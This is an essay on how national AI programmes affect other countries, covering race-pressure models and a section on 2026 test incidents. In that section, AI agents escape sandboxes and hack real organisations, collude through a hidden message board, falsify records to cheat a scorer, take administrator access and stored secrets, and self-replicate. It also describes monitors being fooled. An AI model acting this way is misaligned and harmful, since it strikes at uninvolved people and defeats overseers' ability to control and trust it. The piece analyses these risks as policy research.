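### Can secrecy contain a capability?

Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, appears to think that nobody can restrict powerful offensive cyber tools to well-meaning users any longer. That is how Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a warning from the alliance's cyber agencies in June 2026. The history of closed models supports this view. OpenAI kept the workings of GPT-4o secret, yet the open model DeepSeek V3 roughly matched it on a combined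 set of benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's launch.

Secrecy still affects who gets a capability and when. A rich rival can build its own version within months. A criminal group with $1 million might have to wait two years or more, but if any developer with a similar model publishes the weights, the group can download them the same day. One company's secrecy therefore protects the public from small groups only until another developer, in any country, releases the weights of a similar model.

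The months before an open model with similar abilities comes out can give defenders time to find and fix flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it found able to build sophisticated attacks by itself, only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before the open model GLM-5.3 came out about five months later. People in other countries who use that software benefit once they install its makers' fixes. A clinic whose old system no longer gets updates gains nothing from the delay, and its patients are still exposed when the open model comes out.

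Barnett argues that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained, since controlling the few chips needed to run one is much harder than controlling the thousands needed to train it. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments can control chips more easily than ideas. But if the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling about tenfold a year, a limit on large training runs would cover fewer and fewer dangerous models. Barnett accepts that such a limit would stay effective only if governments also restricted some AI research, which would slow work on useful models too.

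## How one country's AI programme changes what other countries do

A country's AI programme can affect people abroad even if none of them buys or copies its models or suffers an attack, because foreign governments and companies react to it. Race pressure is the incentive to move faster or take less care because a rival may get there first. Foreign governments and companies learn about a programme from a product launch, a budget or a leak, and they fear falling behind. They then spend more money or cut the time they spend on testing and security. The first country sees them catching up and responds in the same way.

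Dafoe mentions Boeing's 737 MAX as a commercial example. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing responded by putting new engines on an old design instead of developing a new aircraft. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people who had no part in the companies' competition.

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, which helped to start a series of competing AI policies in China and the United States. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that the match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. In July 2017 the government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The US Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and in 2021 the commission warned that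 China could overtake the United States and recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year. The American chip restrictions of October 2022 then gave China another reason to develop its own chips.

Each government also had reasons to support AI that were unrelated to its rival. In 2015, a year before the match, China adopted a plan to move into high-tech manufacturing, so it would probably have supported AI anyway, though perhaps later or with less money.

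### The security dilemma

Great powers have no higher authority to protect them, so each ultimately relies on its own strength. When one of them arms itself to feel safer, its neighbours feel less safe and arm themselves too. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and it can arise even if every government wants only to defend itself.

AI makes it hard to tell defence from attack. A model that finds security flaws in a country's own hospital software can find the same flaws in a neighbour's. Inspectors can count missiles, but the computers in a data centre look the same whether people are using them to design medicines or plan a cyberattack.

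Dafoe points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, may also have no point at which a government can safely stop developing it, because a better model could keep giving its owner an advantage. Once a country could be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads added little to its security, and China kept fewer than 300 for nearly six decades. Dafoe also thinks the term "arms race" is largely inaccurate, since most of the rivalry so far has been over supply chains, industry, scientific ability and prestige.

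### What rivals stand to lose

One country's AI programme can reduce a rival's relative power. Suppose two neighbours have equally strong air defences, and one develops AI that lets its drones get past the other's. The second country still has all its missiles, but it can no longer count on repelling an attack. It can only try to match the new system, find an ally or accept the weaker position.

A country loses relative power whenever its neighbour's economy grows faster, but few people think a poor country needs its neighbours' permission to become rich. How much relative power a country loses to another's AI programme depends on what the AI can do and how its owner seems likely to use it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He accepts that the United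 States cannot just stop while China continues, but he also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. If Chinese leaders expected such a lead to be permanent, they would have a strong reason to act before the United States achieved it.

Countries that depend on foreign AI providers can lose access to their models. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). A Danish company that had built its customer service on one of those models would have had to switch or wait, and Danish voters had no influence over the decision. A foreign government could also threaten such a cut-off to win a trade dispute.

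A country can reduce its dependence on foreign AI by paying for a second supplier or running an open-weight model on its own computers. Replacing a chatbot is easy, but an army that has built its planning around a foreign model may need years to switch. Some governments will therefore want developers of their own. Having them makes a country less vulnerable to being cut off, but it also adds competitors to the AI race.

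### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A high μ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

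A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

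s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If the teams know one another's skill, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to set its safety Δ lower than the leader's. This is worth the risk only if the leader's safety is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. The leader therefore takes large risks when it is barely ahead and smaller ones as its lead grows.

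The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. At that value, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in skill by abandoning all precautions.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 56% | 83% |
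| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% | 83% |

In this model, less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and more teams usually raise it. Knowing their relative positions also raises it, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble on catching up. Secrecy might therefore reduce the risk, though Armstrong and colleagues note that it also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

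The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that the first team to finish takes everything and nobody else's AI matters. Real developers release one AI system after another, and followers often catch up within months. A lead that lasts only months is worth less than taking everything, so developers should feel less pressure to cut corners for it. The pressure stays strong if leaders believe that some future system will decide the contest permanently.

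### A game with two countries

A smaller game shows how the risk reaches countries that are not racing. Countries A and B compete for a prize worth 100, such as a commercial and military lead. A disaster would cost every country in the world 300, on top of any gain or loss from the race. If both countries are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 1%. If only one hurries, its chance of winning rises to 80%, and the risk of disaster rises to 6%. If both hurry, each again has a 50% chance of winning, but the risk of disaster is 11%.

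Each racer's expected value is its chance of winning times 100, minus the risk of disaster times 300. When both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 1%, so each racer's expected value is 50 − 3 = 47.

| Choices | Expected value for A | Expected value for B | Expected loss for a bystander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both careful | 47 | 47 | 3 |
| A hurries, B is careful | 62 | 2 | 18 |
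| A is careful, B hurries | 2 | 62 | 18 |
| Both hurry | 17 | 17 | 33 |

If B is careful, A gets 62 by hurrying and 47 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 17 by hurrying and 2 by being careful. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both hurry and get 17 each, although they would have got 47 each if both had been careful.

A bystander such as Kenya cannot win the prize, yet its expected loss rises from 3 to 33. It cannot protect itself from a disaster by declining to take part.

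Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100 to a country, and hurrying raises its chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the risk of disaster by 5. Hurrying then brings an expected gain of 30 and an expected loss of 0.05 × D, where D is the harm a disaster would do to that country. The loss exceeds the gain when D is above 600, so a government that expects a disaster worse than that will slow down for its own sake, without a treaty.

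Fear of the rival raises that threshold. Suppose a country would lose another 100 if it lost the race, perhaps because it expects the winner to dominate it. Hurrying then gains 60 instead of 30, and is worthwhile unless D, the loss from a disaster, exceeds 1,200. A government may also underestimate how much risk it adds. If it believes that its own haste raises the risk by only 1 point, it will hurry as long as D is below 3,000, even without that fear. Dafoe warns that organisations tend to see their own behaviour as safer than their rivals', so each side may take more risks because it thinks the other is the reckless one.

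Two changes to the game would keep both countries careful. One is a penalty of more than 15 for hurrying, which an agreement could impose if the parties were able to detect it. The other is a political penalty of, say, 20 for whichever country hurries first. Under the second change, a country facing a careful rival would get only 42 by hurrying, less than the 47 it gets from care. But if the rival is already hurrying, the country still does better by hurrying too, which gets it 17 rather than 2. Each country therefore does what it expects the other to do, and a false report that the rival has started hurrying could lead both to hurry.

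Dafoe uses a different game, the war of attrition, in which two sides keep raising the risk until one gives up. Rational players who understand the game typically each risk about a third of what the prize is worth to them. A leader who valued victory as highly as avoiding nuclear war would accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Real leaders may go further if they are overconfident, see their honour at stake or do not understand the game until they are in it. Similarly, an auction for $10 in which every bidder must pay can raise more than $10, because some people keep bidding to avoid losing what they have already offered.

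### How developers and governments behaved in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh, but the US and Chinese governments did not.

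Anthropic has also slowed part of its work without waiting for other companies. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

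The delay may set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks, because most of the research that leads to more capable models continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project forecast that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. If the forecast is roughly right, the announcement is weak evidence that a company can resist race pressure, because Anthropic gave up little of its position. Anthropic may still use the six weeks to make its model harder to steal, which would help people abroad even if the delay postponed no capabilities.

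Amodei's proposed waiting period would do more. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain. Researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. The estimate uses the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so it is not an independent check on Lifland's.

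OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want developers to agree on such limits and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. In the game, a shared limit would stop either side from hurrying alone, if each could check on the other. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also states that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which is one reason they might refuse a limit.

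Governments have so far agreed to talk about AI safety. In late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and the White House said the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). Amodei also mentions a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline can correct a false report that a rival has sped up its AI development, but it helps much less if each government would speed up regardless of what the other did.

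Lifland and Amodei disagree about how far one country can slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause now and try hard to negotiate a slowdown, and if that failed, to resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Who is right depends mostly on how long it takes to learn to build such systems safely, which nobody knows. A country with a six-month lead can take six extra months over safety without falling behind, but if safety takes ten years, it needs China's agreement.

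China has less reason to agree to a joint slowdown while the United States restricts its access to chips, because it would be agreeing both to slow down and to stay behind. The United States can answer that lifting the controls would make the race closer, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, close races are more dangerous than uneven ones when the teams know one another's skill. Chinese leaders might accept an arrangement in which both sides face inspections, but they have little reason to accept one that only preserves an American lead.

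A developer that takes more care can also lead its competitors to do the same, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, and recruits choosing between Californian companies put no such pressure on the Chinese government. Still, it gives some reason to think that how others respond to an AI programme depends partly on what its developers make visible.

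### Is a rival's haste its own doing?

A defender of national choice can object that nobody forces a rival to hurry. If the United States expands its AI programme and China cuts its safety tests in response, Chinese officials made that decision and should answer for it. The law often takes a similar view. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people do not usually trace the cause of harm back beyond a person's free and deliberate decision to do it. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife, for example, has not caused the stabbing the buyer later commits.

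Even if this objection is right, it covers only part of the added risk. In the game, when A hurries and B stays careful, the risk of disaster rises from 1% to 6% and a bystander's expected loss rises from 3 to 18. A alone causes that increase, so the objection can apply only to the further rise from 18 to 33 when B hurries too.

In the original game, B would hurry even if A were careful, so neither country can excuse its haste by pointing to the other's. When a political penalty deters whoever goes first, B stays careful until it thinks A has started, so A's decision changes what B does. Blaming a country for a rival's programme therefore requires some evidence that the rival would have acted differently without that country's programme. China's 2017 plan is a hard case because AlphaGo may have changed only its timing and size.

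When the reaction is real, A can often foresee it. If a government announces a plan for lasting military supremacy through AI, and its own advisers warn that its rival will respond with a crash programme, it cannot treat that programme as a surprise. The rival's choice is also not fully free. Hart and Honoré did not treat an act as fully voluntary if a person did it to escape a danger that someone else had created, and a government that fears attack is partly in this position.

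Foreseeability alone is too broad a test of whether a country is responsible for another's reaction. A dictator could promise to start a reckless AI project whenever a neighbour opened a university, and the neighbour could then foresee the result. If that made the neighbour responsible, any government could veto other countries' choices by threatening to overreact. The reaction should therefore also be one that a reasonable government might have in the rival's position. For example, a government could reasonably react out of fear of a weapon that could disable its missiles, but not out of resentment of a better translation app.

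Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a newspaper should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The mob is responsible for what it does, and so is the speaker who provoked it. A state's AI programme can also provoke other countries to different degrees. An AI system for hospitals gives rivals almost no reason to hurry, a general-purpose model gives them some, and a secret military programme with a declared aim of dominance gives them a great deal.

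Blaming one country for a reaction does not mean blaming the other less. If the United States provoked China into cutting its safety tests, China would be fully responsible for the cuts, and the United States could still have been wrong to provoke it. The security dilemma makes blame harder to judge, because even a purely defensive programme can frighten a reasonable rival. It seems too much to ask a country to give up its defence in that case, but it can fairly be asked to take modest steps that would calm the rival, such as announcing large training runs, answering the hotline and letting outsiders check that a civilian project is civilian.

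### Restraint also has effects abroad

A government that holds back still affects other countries. When one side steps back from a contest, the other may become more ambitious or aggressive. Dafoe notes that in most models the overall risk still falls, but by less than if the other side had not reacted. Suppose both countries in the original game are hurrying, and A becomes careful. The risk falls from 11% to 6%. If B then takes extra chances that add 2 percentage points, the risk is 8%, and a bystander's expected loss is 24 instead of 33. The bystander is better off, but A has given up most of its chance at the prize. If B persecutes its critics, its victory may also harm people well beyond A's borders.

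Amodei argues that a democracy that stops building AI leaves it to authoritarian powers. His argument depends on rivals keeping their pace, which is only partly true of those that learn from the leader's papers and train on its models' answers, because they have less to copy when the leader slows down. Chinese officials can also make the same argument about an American government they distrust.

Restraint can also delay benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long pause in AI research could make patients in every country wait longer for some cures. They would have no say in the pause unless their own government joined it.

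## AI systems that act outside their operators' control

AI's effects spread abroad through people's decisions in trade, copying and races. An AI agent, which takes many steps by itself using tools such as a web browser or a command line, can also affect people abroad without anyone intending it. In 2026 four American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' computers during tests.

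### What holds an agent in place

The model inside an agent only produces text. That text can include commands, which an ordinary program runs on a computer before returning the results to the model. The agent can therefore reach whatever that computer can reach. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer that can contact few other machines or none. Permissions determine which accounts and files an agent can use and which payments it can make. People or other AI models may also monitor the agent and stop it.

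None of these limits follows a national border. If the sandbox lets an agent onto the internet, a server in Frankfurt is about as easy to contact as one in the next building. A message from California takes about 45 milliseconds to travel the 9,000 kilometres to Germany through optical fibre. It doesn't go through customs, and the agent can contact the server without identifying which country it is in.

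Some governments filter foreign traffic, but a filter has to identify what to block, and an agent may arrive through another company's computers. Hardly any government would accept the consequences of disconnecting its country from the internet. Although owners can keep many agents out by securing their own computers, the country as a whole cannot refuse the effect.

### Tests that reached real organisations

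On 28 July 2026, security staff at AISI, the British government's testing body, noticed unusual data leaving one of their research systems. They traced it to a hacking exercise that seven models had attempted 122 times in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent evidence, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online.

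In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. The Record reports that the project's maintainers had no connection with the test. AISI found no resulting harm.

By then, Anthropic had already reviewed records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September the company disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which that review had missed. Before announcing it, the company had widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and found no others as serious.

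In all four incidents, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database of real records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

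OpenAI's agents broke through the controls that kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces this to a set of very difficult hacking tasks. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

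The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check they were trying to fool.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May while an outside security firm was testing it. Google learned of this at the end of July and judged that it did not require public disclosure (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). In a second OpenAI case, the company's models broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

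### Where everyone was

All the developers are American, but that does not make their victims foreign. The companies have mostly not named the organisations their models entered.

| Incident | Developer | Who ran the test | What the agents reached | Location of those affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British test, July | Anthropic and OpenAI (US) | AISI (UK) | GitHub (US) and an unnamed software project | Maintainers' location not disclosed |
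| Four Claude incidents, from January | Anthropic (US) | Anthropic, using exercises built by the security company Irregular | Unnamed organisations and a public software repository | Not disclosed |
| Gemini, May | Google (US) | An outside security firm | Three companies | Not disclosed |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI (US) | OpenAI | Hugging Face, a US company with offices in New York and Paris | Machines in four regions, countries not disclosed |

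The British test is the only one that certainly crossed a border. The British agency AISI gave American models a task, and the models misused GitHub, an American platform. GitHub and AISI then had to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

The victims in the other cases may all have been American, but nothing in the accounts suggests that the agents chose targets by country. One company was hit because of its name. Another had a security scanner that automatically installed the malicious package, and an agent found a third while searching about 9,000 targets for one it could enter. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, alerted the Thai public to the OpenAI incident in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), but the alert is not evidence that the agents reached anyone in Thailand.

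Finding the source of an attack can also take time. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system without identifying its owner. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the target had been a foreign defence ministry, its government might have spent those five days preparing a response to a hostile state. An accident in a test could then provoke a reaction that makes an AI race more dangerous.

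### Models that nobody had released

OpenAI (2026) stated in an update to its first disclosure that the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype it never intended to release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, before Anthropic released the model in February. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI was testing it without Anthropic's usual filters.

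A government that forbids the release of a dangerous model, or keeps its weights secret, can still expose people abroad to it. The risk begins when someone runs the model as an agent on a computer with internet access, perhaps months before any customer hears of it. A safety law that covers only products on the market would therefore apply too late.

It helps to check a model before staff use it, but a short check can miss what happens in long runs. Anthropic added a 24-hour review before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

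Stopping these tests would also harm outsiders. Developers switch off a model's filters to learn what it could do for an attacker, and without such tests they would know less about the models they release. OpenAI also told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had discovered, so other users can benefit from the fixes.

### From an incident to loss of control

In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. In the 2026 incidents, models acted against their operators' intentions, but in most cases staff could end the runs once they understood what was happening, because the models ran on computers that their developers or testers controlled.

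In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues consider much more serious cases, in which regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. For that to happen, AI systems would have to be able to undermine human control, tend to do so, and operate in a setting that allowed it. People would also have to miss the problem or respond too late.

Some of the report's judgements about agents' abilities are already out of date. In February 2026 it described long autonomous operation as not yet feasible, because agents lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. But the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one of them took place the month before the report came out. OpenAI's agents kept their attack going for days, divided up the work and passed on what they had learned.

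Agents have also become better at getting round oversight. Bengio and colleagues cited laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the OpenAI agents whose transcripts they examined had falsified parts of their own records. These were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automatic scorer, not people, but investigators rely on the same records. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents.

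To survive a shutdown, an agent would also need a copy of its weights elsewhere and a computer able to run them. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that models could do many of the steps involved but posed no credible threat of completing them all. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues had a model copy itself from a machine in Canada to deliberately vulnerable machines in the United States, Finland and India. This took under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction.

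Escaping from a real developer is harder because developers guard the weights of their best models, and computers powerful enough to run them cost money. When Mythos 5 needed a phone number during its incident, it tried several ways to get the money for one and failed, but it then found a way to do without.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. David Rein, who looked for weaknesses inside Anthropic, found some monitors trivial to fool. He also found the models "comically bad" at key parts of the process, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR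 report* (2026).

The evidence on whether models tend to act outside their operators' control is mixed. In July Anthropic said its first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. By September the company had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless about possible harm. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

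Yet Claude was still trying to complete the exercise it had been given, and Anthropic found no sign of any other goal. Some of OpenAI's agents went further, abandoning their own tasks to collect access and passwords for the group. OpenAI's security staff wiped the agents' message board while repairing the system, apparently without realising its significance, and the agents rebuilt it. This behaviour still falls well short of resisting people who are deliberately trying to shut an agent down.

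A model can also become more dangerous even as its behavior improves. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned released model so far, but also more capable of working around restrictions than earlier models. Mythos Preview may therefore misbehave less often but do more damage when it does.

An agent's opportunity to act outside its operators' control depends mostly on what people connect it to. Bengio and colleagues contrast a customer-service chatbot with a system that could use its access to cloud computing to create copies of itself. Developers' own networks offer a great deal of opportunity. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. According to Axios, they could read 956 stored secrets, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

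### Why it would not stay in one country

Suppose an escaped agent can copy itself, and each copy makes r further copies on average before somebody removes it. After t rounds of copying, n copies become n × rᵗ. For example, 100 copies become about 11 after ten rounds if r is 0.8, and about 620 if r is 1.2. Defenders therefore need to keep r below 1, but they don't have to stop every copy at once.

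A country can shut down a rogue AI agent only on computers within its borders, because its police have no power to switch off machines abroad. Copies in other countries can keep trying to get back in. The agent could keep running in a few countries with poorly guarded data centres, which would leave every country exposed. A frontier model is easier to find than smaller software because it needs several specialised processors and cannot run on an ordinary phone. The companies that own such processors could search for it if they knew what to look for and their governments worked together.

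An agent could also do harm worldwide without leaving its operator's computers. If it took over a cloud service or software used by hospitals in fifty countries, all those hospitals would depend on how quickly one operator regained control. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider even human extinction plausible.

### How likely is it?

Other experts think such an outcome is implausible, because they believe either that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first. Details of the 2026 incidents give this view considerable support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the models in both organisations' tests ran without their usual safeguards. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible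 within the rules. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100 when it tested them with ChatGPT's normal set-up.

People also stopped the agents. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, and the software maintainer rejected the malicious code. Hugging Face used largely its own AI to detect and contain its intruders before it knew who owned them. Anthropic's four incidents came from only seven runs, and a search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity.

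Some of this is less reassuring because the incidents took time to discover or understand. AISI's hour began with the alert, but the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, three days earlier. A team at OpenAI saw early signs in late May, almost two months before the company understood what was happening. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. Its first disclosure covered three organisations, and the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusion. AISI also thinks that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on someone being alert.

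Measured against all 481 million transcripts, the behaviour looks rarer than it may be in the conditions that matter. Only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to examine them further. When Anthropic recreated a faulty exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate fell to about 30% for two newer models, which took such action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

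Permissive conditions are a good reason to doubt that an ordinary customer's chatbot will behave this way. They are a weaker defence of the research itself, because AISI describes such conditions as common practice in testing frontier models. Filters that exist only in the commercial version don't protect a stranger whose computer an agent enters during testing.

Better monitoring would probably have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but they were not running on those tests. Monitoring can also fail. One type Anthropic tried would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

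No agent in 2026 came close to surviving a determined effort to switch it off. One of the outside investigators of the OpenAI incident therefore went further than the evidence when they called it "a major warning shot", and possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence. Even before the July attack, however, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The incidents make it harder to dismiss the risk of catastrophe on the ground that agents cannot work for long, cooperate or get past the controls around them, but they are not enough to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

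## Where a nation's choice stops being its own affair

Justinian's code of Roman law contained a maxim that what affects everyone alike needs everyone's approval. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Dahl doubted that anyone would find a better general principle, but he recognized that it could extend voting rights across borders. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) recounts that a friend in Latin America had told him half-seriously that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. A hospital director in Nairobi could now make the same argument for a say in American AI policy.

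Philosophers disagree about when a nation's choice gives outsiders a rightful complaint. The four main answers are when it affects them at all, when it affects their important interests, when it significantly harms them, and when their country cannot refuse its effects. Philosophers also disagree about what the complaint entitles outsiders to, which could be a vote, compensation or only a fair hearing.

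### Any effect on outsiders

The political theorist Robert Goodin argues for the broadest line, which gives a say to everyone a decision could affect. Suppose a government can spend a billion dollars either on an AI model for its own hospitals or on vaccines for Mozambique. Lives in Mozambique would change only if it bought the vaccines. A rule that gave a say only to people whose situation changes would therefore include Mozambicans only if the government chose the vaccines, and nobody would know who could take part until the government had decided.

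Goodin's solution (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, is to include "all those who probably will be affected by any possible decision". A government could spend its money on almost anyone, so that means nearly everyone in the world. Goodin accepted in a 2007 article, quoted by Lagerspetz (2015) in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, that ideally almost everybody on earth would have a vote on almost every decision made anywhere.

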